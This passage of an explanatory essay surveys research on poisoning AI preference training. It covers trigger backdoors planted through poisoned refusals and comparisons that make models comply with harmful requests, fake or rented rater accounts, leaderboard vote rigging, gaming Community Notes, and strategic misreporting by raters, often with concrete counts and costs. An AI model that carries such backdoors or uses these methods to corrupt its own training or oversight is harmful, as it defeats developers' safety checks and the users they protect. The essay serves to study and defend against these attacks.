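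The last column of the table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The DPO results are for the smallest Qwen3 model.

| Refusals poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Training on comparisons | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Not yet started | Over 90% |
| Up to 4% | None | DPO | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | DPO | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | 100% |
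| None | 5% | Reward model and PPO | Near zero |
| 2% | 5% | Reward model and PPO | Much higher in larger models, none in the smallest |

The first row is an example of local contamination. Two percent of the refusals is only 90 examples, less than 0.4% of all the example answers, but contaminating them was enough to make the model comply almost every time.

The trigger then stopped working after clean preference training, but it worked again when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the second stage as well, so the clean training had only suppressed it. Poisoned refusals did nothing after clean training, and a poisoned reward model did nothing on its own, but the two together broke the larger models. A developer who tested each source of data separately would have found no effect.

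The likely reason is that PPO can reward only what the model writes. The false labels trained the reward model to score harmful answers highly when the trigger appeared, but a model that always refuses never writes a harmful answer for PPO to reinforce. Once a few poisoned refusals have led the model to comply, PPO can reinforce its harmful answers. DPO does not require the model to write the harmful answer, because that answer is already in the dataset and training raises its probability relative to the safe one.

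Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may also have resisted their false labels because honest raters disagree so often that it already has to tolerate many labels that look wrong. They also assumed that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. With fresh prompts, the trigger might never appear during reinforcement learning, and the language model could not then learn what the reward model had learned about it.

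DPO is sometimes hard to poison too. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference pairs but succeeded on only 30% of new prompts with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned pairs. This may be because DPO trains a model to widen the gap in likelihood between two responses, which the model can do by making the honest response less likely without making the attacker's response likely enough to appear. These models were also trained for only one pass through the data, whereas the effect Pathmanathan and colleagues measured grew with repeated passes.

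Theory gives less reason to trust the reward model as a defence. With perfect training, RLHF and DPO produce the same language model. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many comparisons an attacker must add to push each method towards a chosen target. Their results suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than RLHF does when the target is far from that model, which is the opposite of what the experiments would suggest.

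The difference may arise because the theory assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best possible policy for the poisoned reward. In real training, a model may never try a harmful answer and so never be rewarded for one. If that is what protected the models in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, an algorithm that explores more widely could weaken the protection.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

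For an attacker with only a few accounts, it matters whether success requires a certain number of false labels or a certain share of the total. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same question on pretraining text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted a trigger that made the models write gibberish.

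The trigger worked in every model with 250 poisoned documents and in none with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and they made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

They found the same pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. However, they always used equal numbers of honest refusals and poisoned examples, so half the harmful-request examples were poisoned every time, and the additional clean data consisted of harmless requests. This is good evidence that unrelated data does not dilute an attack, but it doesn't show how far additional honest refusals would.

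No later experiment appears to have repeated this test on preference data. Theory suggests that the result would not hold for a general shift. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the analysis by Nika and colleagues implies that to cause such a shift, an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

The two findings are compatible because many honest labels counteract a general shift, but none involve the trigger. Suppose honest raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and an attacker adds labels that always favour B. To bring A's share down to 50%, the attacker needs 40 false labels if there are 100 honest ones, and 400 if there are 1,000. Labels on unrelated questions hardly affect this calculation.

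The same arithmetic should apply to a shift in one category, counting only the labels in that category. A million extra labels about cooking and travel would therefore do little to protect a safety constraint on fraud.

The length attack shows that a general shift can also take few poisoned labels. RankPoison made answers considerably longer by poisoning 5% of the labels, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 25% in their attack on harmlessness without a trigger. The two experiments measured different things, but part of the reason for the gap may be that harmlessness raters were not judging length, so their labels did little to counteract the shift toward longer answers. By contrast, every honest label in a harmlessness dataset bears on whether harmful answers are acceptable.

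### A platform that changes one category

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) reports the closest experiment to an attack on one category. The attacker is the training platform and the raters are honest, so checking the raters would not reveal the attack. A customer uploads comparisons to make a model less hateful. The platform uses a classifier to find the comparisons that involve hate speech, swaps the preferred and rejected responses in some or all of them, and trains the reward model on the result.

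Entezami and Naseh used 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which their classifier marked as containing hate speech. Flipping a quarter of those changed about 390 labels, or 6% of the dataset, and lowered one reward model's accuracy on a general test set from 65.7% to 63.7%. When the platform flipped every hate-speech comparison, accuracy fell to 59.1%. A second reward model's accuracy fell less with the same flips, from 66.7% to 63.4%. A customer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack, especially without an unmanipulated model for comparison.

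The researchers then used the reward models to train three GPT-2 language models with PPO and scored the results with a reward model trained on the original labels. Flipping a quarter of the hate-speech comparisons was enough to change the distribution of scores noticeably. Scores generally fell, most clearly when the platform had flipped all the comparisons, but the largest language model did not follow the same pattern as the other two.

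The evidence for harm in the final model is fairly weak. The experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 model, in versions with at most 762 million parameters. Nobody read the answers to judge whether they were hateful, and the reward model that scored them matched raters' judgments only about two-thirds of the time. The test prompts also came from a collection the researchers had assembled around hate speech, so the experiment could not show whether the change stayed within that category.

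### What remains untested for safety limits

No published experiment appears to have corrupted only a cost model's labels and then measured the language model trained under the resulting limit. None of the experiments above corrupted the labels of a defined subgroup of raters or used a max-min objective. RankPoison altered only harmlessness comparisons, but those comparisons trained an ordinary reward model, and the attacker wanted longer answers.

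The attacks on preference data all flipped or added comparisons. None falsified the safe/unsafe labels, which set the zero line between safe and unsafe in *Safe RLHF*. The results make it plausible that false labels would shift a cost model's scores, since a cost model learns partly from the same kind of comparison as a reward model. They do not show how far the zero line would move.

The protection that PPO seemed to provide may be weaker in constrained training. Sanderson and colleagues' poisoned reward model had to supply the whole incentive for a harmful answer. In constrained training, a separate helpfulness reward may already favour a frank answer about fraud, so the corrupted cost model only has to stop penalizing it. The language model would still have to write such an answer before training could reinforce it, but the incentive would be stronger.

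An attack that makes the limit too strict might succeed even more easily. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can already write refusals, so reinforcement learning would readily find answers that the corrupted cost model scores as safe. Most of the safety experiments tried to make models more harmful, so they provide little evidence on this.

Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack without a trigger is probably the best guide to how many labels an attack on one category would need. All their data concerned harmlessness, so the honest labels opposed the attacker directly, as they would within a category. An attacker who chose which 25% of the labels to corrupt did as much damage as turning the whole dataset into noise. In the earlier fraud example, that share would be 500 of the 2,000 fraud labels. Smaller shares could move borderline cases, while raters who could not choose their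 items might need more. The 0.5% result for hidden triggers, equivalent to ten fraud labels, does not apply here because the other 1,990 labels would be honest answers to the same question.

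## Fake, duplicated and copied raters

In the fraud example, each rater supplied 200 labels, so corrupting 500 labels would take at least three rater accounts, but one person could hold all three. If one person can open several accounts, the number of accounts no longer shows how many people judged the data, and both majority votes in a two-to-one decision may come from the same person.

### Why strangers are hard to count

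The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, on peer-to-peer networks in which strangers' computers store copies of one another's files. Keeping five copies protects a file only if the five computers belong to different people. Douceur asked how a member could know that they do without a trusted authority to check identities.

The only direct evidence that two accounts belong to different participants is a test that one participant couldn't pass for both, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved that a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members, and that one participant can collect any number of identities if the tests happen at different times. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker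 with three accounts can admit any number of additional accounts.

Suppose a system works properly as long as no more than 20% of its accounts are corrupt. If each attacker can run ten accounts, the system can tolerate only about 2% of its participants being attackers.

A short test for every new account on a rating platform discourages one person from opening fifty accounts, because they would have to sit through the test fifty times. If software can pass the test, one person can open those accounts without spending that time and attention.

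### The price of a category

If n honest accounts and s fake ones each supply the same number of labels, the fake share is s/(n + s). To reach a share f, an attacker needs

s = f × n / (1 − f)

The number of fake accounts needed to capture a group is proportional to the number of honest accounts in it, so small groups are easier to capture. The group sizes in the table are invented but plausible.

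| Group of raters | Honest accounts | Fake accounts for a 10% share | For 20% | For 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,112 | 2,500 | 6,667 |
| Speakers of one language | 200 | 23 | 50 | 134 |
| Fraud raters in that language | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

An attacker needs even fewer fake accounts if each one does more work than an honest account. If s fake accounts each do k times as much work as each of n honest ones, they supply ks/(n + ks) of the labels. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the busiest 50 or so workers made roughly twenty times as many attempts as the others. Two fake accounts working at that rate among 200 honest raters would supply a sixth of the labels.

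The low prices in the last row assume that the attacker can get the accounts into the category. If the developer drew its fraud raters at random from all 10,000 people, the attacker would again need about 2,500 accounts to expect a 20% share. But the developer can only use people who read the language in question, and there may be few of them.

### Ratings from ordinary users

AI companies also learn from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so anyone with an account can be a rater without being recruited or trained. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who wanted to teach a model something false. The user could write prompts and rate answers but could not write the answers, so the prompts had to lead the model to state the falsehood some of the time. The user then approved those answers.

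The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small public model, and the training method KTO, which uses separate approvals and disapprovals instead of comparisons. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

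Extra honest feedback gave little protection. In an experiment with fake financial news, training on 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and suggest this is because the ordinary feedback was about other things. The attacker had probably supplied nearly all the ratings on the subject, as with the hidden triggers in the previous section. By contrast, honest users would also be rating answers about fraud.

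The false beliefs also didn't carry over from two-choice questions to open ones, where the model reverted to its original answers even after training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers. With DPO instead of KTO, the reported effect was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

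Insecure code was the exception. After training on the usual 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained a particular security flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. That is worrying for safety limits, because a model can usually write both the harmful answer and the refusal, and the ratings only have to change which one it tends to write.

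One person could give 200 ratings from a single account. If the company counted only the first ten from each account, the same attack would need twenty accounts.

### Votes on a leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits scores to the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies most reward models. The votes are now worth a lot of money. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

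Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that simple software could identify a chosen model from its answers with over 95% accuracy, which would let people vote for a favourite even when the models' names are hidden. They then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes.

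Moving the lowest-ranked model in the study up four places took an attacker 381 votes, while moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. The lowest-ranked model needed far fewer votes because it had only 2,443 genuine ones, compared with 47,703 for the other, although the attacker's votes equalled a larger share of its genuine total (16%, compared with 7%). The attacker also had to submit many more prompts than votes, about 24,000 and 206,000 respectively, because the chosen model rarely came up.

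An attacker can avoid most of that waiting by voting in every comparison, including those without the favoured model. The formula links all the scores, so a defeat for a rival's rival can also help. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack and improved models' rankings with only hundreds of rigged votes. A reward model's scores are linked in a similar way, so false labels can also affect the scores of items they aren't attached to.

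Even fewer votes can change the result of a close contest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searched for the most influential votes in a set of 57,477 and found that removing two of them changed the top-ranked model. The top two models were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. Similarly, when a response scores near a cost model's zero line, a small change in its score can decide whether it counts as harmful.

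All of this was simulated. When Huang and colleagues published their work in January 2025, the site's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking and were already adding defences.

### When agreement across a divide is required

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a rule designed to resist crowds of like-minded voters. Users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, which is why researchers call this a bridging rule. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the formula at its core:

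predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The system estimates every term except the ratings themselves, and a note needs a score above 0.40. For a single note, this amounts to drawing a straight line through the ratings, with raters arranged by viewpoint, and reading off its height in the middle. Suppose fifty raters at −0.4 on the viewpoint scale all rate a note 1 (helpful), and the only rater at +0.4 rates it 0. The line's height in the middle is 0.5. Another fifty approvals from the left would leave it there, but one more approval from the right would raise it to 0.75. (The real calculation also adjusts for leniency and pulls scores towards zero.)

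The rule makes raters on the smaller side pivotal, much as max-min training does for a worst-off minority. It also assumes that the system knows which side each rater is on, which the system infers from past ratings. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that rated old notes to appear to hold chosen views. The accounts' inferred views covered most of the range found among real users.

The researchers then used X's published data to calculate how many such accounts it would take to push a weak note over the threshold. Fewer than ten ratings were enough for up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median, and for at most 1% of those in the bottom quarter. The researchers put the cost at $30.50 a note, nearly all of it for keeping ten phone-verified accounts at about $3 a month each.

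That is what it takes to beat the core formula alone. X has other safeguards, including a search for accounts that often rate the same notes together, and a newly published note may then receive honest ratings that take it down again. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and X introduced a further defence as part of the study.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite aim, suppressing good notes, in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They ran X's code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters marked down every note they recognised as helpful, the system published no helpful notes. When about 20% did so only to notes with one political slant, the system published none of the helpful notes with that slant, and the others were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, 5%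 could be enough. Even without attackers, the simulated system failed to publish at least 30% of helpful notes.

Ten accounts and 12% of all raters are very different requirements. Truong and colleagues scattered their bad raters at random over 20,000 notes, while Selvam and colleagues' attacker sent every account to one note. If raters can choose their work, an attacker who wants to shift a single harm category is closer to Selvam and colleagues' case.

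X's code includes a filter that discards raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, the filter removed most bad raters when there were few of them. Once they made up about 12% of the pool, they began to determine the outcomes, so their ratings matched and the filter kept them. A developer who scores raters by their agreement with the majority could face the same problem inside a small category, while attackers are still few in the pool as a whole.

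### Real people with the same answers

Raters can also lose their independence without any fake accounts. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for having AI do work that was supposed to reflect their own judgement. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* reported that data workers in Brazil used ChatGPT to classify material because they were under pressure and had poor guidelines.

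A little arithmetic shows what a developer loses. If m of n raters copy the same model's answer and the rest judge independently, their average is only as reliable as that of

n² / (m² + n − m)

independent raters. With four copiers among ten raters, the result is 4.5. With 400 among 1,000, it is 6.2. Hiring a hundred times as many people has added the equivalent of fewer than two.

The copied model's mistakes are a bigger problem than this loss of precision. If the model wrongly approves a certain kind of fraud answer, four copiers in ten shift the limit on such answers as far as four colluders would in the earlier example, even if nobody intends it. The copiers also agree with one another, which raises the developer's agreement figures. The model may well be more accurate than a tired worker on most items, but a developer who wanted AI ratings could have collected them directly and checked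 them as AI ratings.

Some human raters mean harm. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage training, and at other times chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people rated the same material. If so, the contractor was probably right, but one rater would make more difference in a category with only eight.

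Fully automated raters are technically possible. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports building an AI agent that passed 99.8% of checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles and questions designed to expose software. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that the usual checks were built to catch careless people, not a program that reads every instruction.

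Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that such warnings are exaggerated and confuse separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer was "not yet", also with authors from Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called that analysis rigorous but thought coordinated fraud by people was a broader problem. This debate is about surveys, and automation may be more or less common in rating work.

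### Accounts for sale

Coordinated fraud often begins with a genuine account. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a similar trade in accounts at companies that supply AI training data, including Scale AI's Outlier. Prolific accounts were also for sale, although the company was advertising "100% human, ID-checked participants" in July 2025, as *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes.

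The trade in accounts exists because these companies pay much more for the same work in rich countries. A European or American passes the identity check, then splits the pay with someone else who does the work. One worker in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch's undercover reporters that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. One dealer said he produced ten accounts a day, and another man said Outlier had blocked 40 of his. The reporters could not confirm such figures. Some sellers were swindlers, including one who took $100 for an account, asked for another $50 and never delivered it. Outlier replied that it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts.

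The buyers wanted better wages, and nothing suggests that they falsified labels. But someone who manages forty verified accounts could direct forty sets of ratings, because an identity check only confirms that a real person opened each account and doesn't establish who uses it afterwards.

### Defences and their cost to honest raters

*Identity checks* come closest to solving the problem in theory. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but notes that in practice someone has to check identities by hand or in person, and that the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. Rented accounts add another difficulty, because their owners have no reason to report the rental. A platform could repeat the check during work, for instance by asking for a live photograph, but this would intrude more on privacy.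 The intrusion is most serious for some of the people whose ratings are hardest to replace, such as members of a persecuted minority who judge hate speech against their own group. Selvam and colleagues also warn that stricter checks shut out legitimate contributors, and Huang and colleagues expect people to behave differently once they have to log in.

Recruiting by invitation needs fewer documents. It works if the first members are honest and careful about whom they invite, but Douceur's result on vouching means a few bad members can bring in many more. It also favours people who already know a rater, so a pool that begins with few speakers of a language may keep having few.

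A *charge for each account*, perhaps a refundable deposit, makes an attack more expensive in proportion to the number of accounts it uses. Honest raters would have to pay it too. A $70 deposit would be two hours' pay for a rater on $35 an hour but could be several days' pay for someone in a low-wage country. If two accounts are enough to capture a category, the charge would have to be very large to deter anyone with a serious motive.

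*Limits on each account* work better in small categories. If nobody may supply more than 20 of the 2,000 fraud labels, the developer needs 100 raters instead of 10, and an attacker needs 20 accounts instead of 2 to supply 20% of the labels. The developer then has to train ten times as many people, and each honest rater earns a tenth as much from the category, which most hurts skilled raters who depend on steady work.

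*Random assignment* stops attackers from choosing their targets. Suppose ten fake accounts join 990 honest ones, and the developer gives each item to three raters drawn at random. The fake accounts would form a majority on about 0.03% of items. If they could choose which items to rate, they could form a majority on any item. X's new defence uses the same idea. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimate that asking a random 1% of users would make an attack a hundred times as expensive.

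This defence requires no documents or money from honest raters, but they can no longer choose their subjects, which matters when the subject is suicide or child abuse. It is also weak when the pool of raters is small. If the same ten fake accounts joined only 20 honest speakers of a language, they would form a majority on 25% of items.

Finally, a developer can look for *correlated answers*. Two honest raters who each depart from the majority on 10% of items, for unrelated reasons, should do so together on about 1%, or two items out of 200. Two accounts with one owner might do so on twenty. The test needs raters to label many of the same items, and in AIMS, where one student labelled each of most prompts, there would have been little to compare. Paying three people for every item provides the overlap but triples the cost. (Statistical methods can also reduce the weight of suspicious ratings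 without removing the raters.)

A careful attacker can hide from some of these tests. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the defender could detect an attacker who favoured one model and voted at random on the others, but not one who voted on the others according to the public ranking. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking let the defender detect the second attacker too, but it misled everyone else who used the ranking.

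Raters' answers can also correlate for innocent reasons. Raters from the same community may share an unusual view of a slur because they know how people use it, and a filter that treats their agreement as collusion would remove the people the developer most needed to hear from. Checks for answers copied from AI could also remove honest raters. Cox obtained instructions that tell reviewers to look for an overall pattern instead of using AI detectors, which are described there as unreliable. Reviewers watch for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. They are forbidden to tell raters why they are under suspicion, since that would help cheats to hide. An honest rater who works quickly could therefore lose the job without learning what to dispute.

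## Real raters who rate strategically

Suppose three raters, each a real person with one account, score how strict a limit on answers about fraud should be, from 0 (answer everything) to 10 (refuse everything). Their honest scores are 4, 5 and 6, and the developer sets the limit at the average, which is 5. The rater who wants 6 can get it by reporting 9, because 4, 5 and 9 average 6. The defences against fake accounts would not detect this.

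The others can retaliate. If the strictest rater reports 10 and the most lenient reports 0, the average returns to 5, but the developer can no longer tell from the scores what those two people think.

If the developer uses the median, or middle score, reports of 4, 5 and 9 still give a limit of 5. The strict rater cannot raise it with any score, and would lower it by reporting a score below 5. Likewise, the lenient rater cannot lower it, and the middle rater already has the limit they want. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The median has this property if each rater has one ideal and likes a result less the further it is from that ideal. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) attributes this finding to the economist Hervé Moulin. Even raters who coordinate cannot misreport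 in a way that benefits all of them.

The median achieves this by ignoring how far the other scores lie from the middle. If the strict rater honestly wanted 10, the limit would still be 5. Hao and Duan add that the median gives the most accurate rater no extra weight, so the median's errors accumulate over repeated rounds. They instead weight raters by past accuracy and prove that this keeps the raters honest. But their raters report things like traffic jams, which road sensors later confirm. Preference labels typically have no "true label" to check against, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, because raters can legitimately differ.

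### What strategyproof training costs

Describing a language model's behaviour takes more than one number, and raters have more ways to lie when there are several dimensions. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters who train a whole model. Each response has a list of d known features, such as how much detail it gives. A rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of those features, and the weights are private. Each rater compares n fixed pairs of responses. Honest raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their true weights, while strategic raters choose as someone with different weights would. Every rater wants the finished model to score well on their own true weights. The developer wants the highest average reward across raters.

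One of their examples shows how to manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, the method that protects whoever is worst off. Responses in the example have two features, which we can call detail and warnings. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warnings. Rater 1 cares only about detail, and rater 2 gives each feature half the weight.

| | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|
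| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, pretending to hate warnings | 0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the lowest reward is 0.5 under A and 0.375 under B, so the method picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warnings as much as they like detail, A appears to give rater 1 a reward of 0, and the method picks B. Rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls to 0.375. The same lie works against a method that maximizes average reward if rater 2 cares only about warnings.

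A single strategic rater can also do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and an average-based method then picks a response that is almost worthless to everyone. The other raters' preferences in this case are mild enough that one exaggerated claim matches all of them combined. A developer could block this version of the attack by rescaling everyone's preferences to the same strength, but would then lose information about who really cares more.

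No method can prevent strategic rating in general without a large loss of reward. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, states that a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more outcomes must let one voter decide alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any voting problem can be rewritten as a training problem, so the theorem carries over. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the other nine, and all ten value a shared second choice at 0.99. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, while a method that lets one rater decide achieves a total of about 1, even if it picks that rater at random. In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. This limit falls as raters are added, and collecting more labels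 does not raise it.

Their remedy, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is only approximately strategyproof and needs further assumptions. It estimates each rater's weights separately and finds which other weights are consistent with that rater's data. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

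The main assumption is that the model can vary each feature independently, so adding detail never means giving fewer warnings. The best model then has as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. Each feature is decided separately, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating, as with the three scores above. In the table, by contrast, the choice was between two fixed bundles of detail and warnings, so a rater could gain by lying about warnings. Real safety limits often involve such bundles, because an answer that fully explains a fraud can hardly also be harmless.

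The other condition concerns data. With few comparisons, the developer may get the sign of a weight wrong, and a lie can then pay a little. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n]

Here κ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the models that training could produce. This guarantee requires good data about every model that a lie might lead to, whereas guarantees for this kind of training usually require good data only about the best model. Raters cannot influence κ, because it depends on the comparisons they receive and not on their answers. For a rater with 200 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.27 if there are 15 features but about 4.5 if there are 4,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only if a short list of features captures what raters care about, or if each rater makes far more comparisons.

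Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the method approaches the best average reward as raters and comparisons increase. Their proof treats the median weight as approaching the average weight, which is safe when opinions are spread symmetrically but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 30% of raters strongly want warnings (a weight of 1) and 70% mildly dislike them (−0.1). The average weight is 0.23, but the median is −0.1 however many raters take part, so the model gives as few warnings as it can. Using the median prevents a minority from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also prevents a minority that cares more from showing it.

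### When raters can only vote

Ordinary RLHF may be harder to manipulate than these results suggest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume linear preferences, but study training on pooled labels. If users ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw, the trained model serves each rater as well, on average, as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater chose. If seven of ten raters choose the frank answer to a question, the lottery gives that answer 70% of the time.

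If raters also always choose the response they prefer, each has one vote per question. Voting for the response they like less could only make that response more common, so the rule is strategyproof. Pooled training approaches this rule as raters' choices become more predictable.

Raters can exaggerate again when they are undecided. Someone who slightly prefers cautious answers might choose them in 60% of similar comparisons. As one of ten raters, that person adds 6 percentage points to the cautious answers' share, but could add 10 by choosing them every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that overstating a preference always benefits the rater in this setting, and that the benefit grows with the overstatement.

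The two papers are compatible because raters can do different things in each. Kleine Buening and colleagues let raters change how often they choose a response, which conveys how strongly they prefer it. In the setting where Wojtowicz and colleagues find a strategyproof rule, raters can change only which response they choose, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

The earlier example also shows the loss in combined reward. If one rater cares only about detail, the other cares only about warnings, and each has one vote, the model gives A half the time and B half the time. The first rater already votes for B and can do nothing more. The two raters' combined reward is 0.875, whereas always giving A would yield 1.

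This loss has no limit in the worst case, where a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers. Protecting a minority from abuse may be closer to this worst case.

The strategyproof result is only partly reassuring for a safety constraint. Raters are most likely to hesitate over borderline responses, which gives them room to exaggerate, and those responses determine where the limit lies. The result also assumes that anyone who prefers caution always wants more of it, but the rater in the opening example wanted a 6, not a 10. Finally, neither paper models a limit on average cost like the one in *Safe RLHF*. Under such a limit, voting honestly on each question would no longer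 be the best strategy for a fraud rater who wants franker medical answers. That rater could mark fraud answers as safe, because a lower cost in one category leaves room for a higher cost in the others.

### Whether raters do this

An and Du note that raters who understand how their ratings are combined have an incentive to misreport. Pooled training resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats, so a rater can help a favourite by marking down its closest rival. Few raters probably think this way. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots but would likely become one as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

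People behave differently when they think they are training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when they would not benefit from the training. They continued to do so after the researchers told them their choices no longer trained anything.

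Participants seem to have acted more from principle or habit than calculation. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) found that participants rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more, both immediately and later. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool suggests that people may simply have followed their natural dislike of such offers. The experiments show that raters may change their answers to influence what an AI learns, but not that they plan their lies as the theorems assume.

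Money is a more familiar motive. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many Mechanical Turk workers lie about their demographics, experience or devices to qualify for better-paid tasks. These lies can put workers in a rater subgroup where they don't belong.

### Taking the job to influence the model

A group can shift a safety constraint without fake accounts or false labels if enough of its members become raters. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Data collection for AI alignment* openly recommends jobs on AI companies' labelling teams as a quick way to gain experience and promotion. People concerned about AI safety have also proposed reaching existing raters through online advertisements and short guides on subjects such as caution in labelling harmful content. This could influence many more labels than placing a few activists in rating jobs, but the effect would be hard to verify, and raters might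 see it as ideological interference.

Either approach could shift a small category. Suppose two newcomers who took the job because they worry about fraud join eight other fraud raters and sincerely mark every borderline answer harmful. Some of those answers would cross the zero line, as in the earlier example, where two colluders marked everything harmful. The two cases would differ only on plainly safe answers, which the sincere newcomers would still mark safe.

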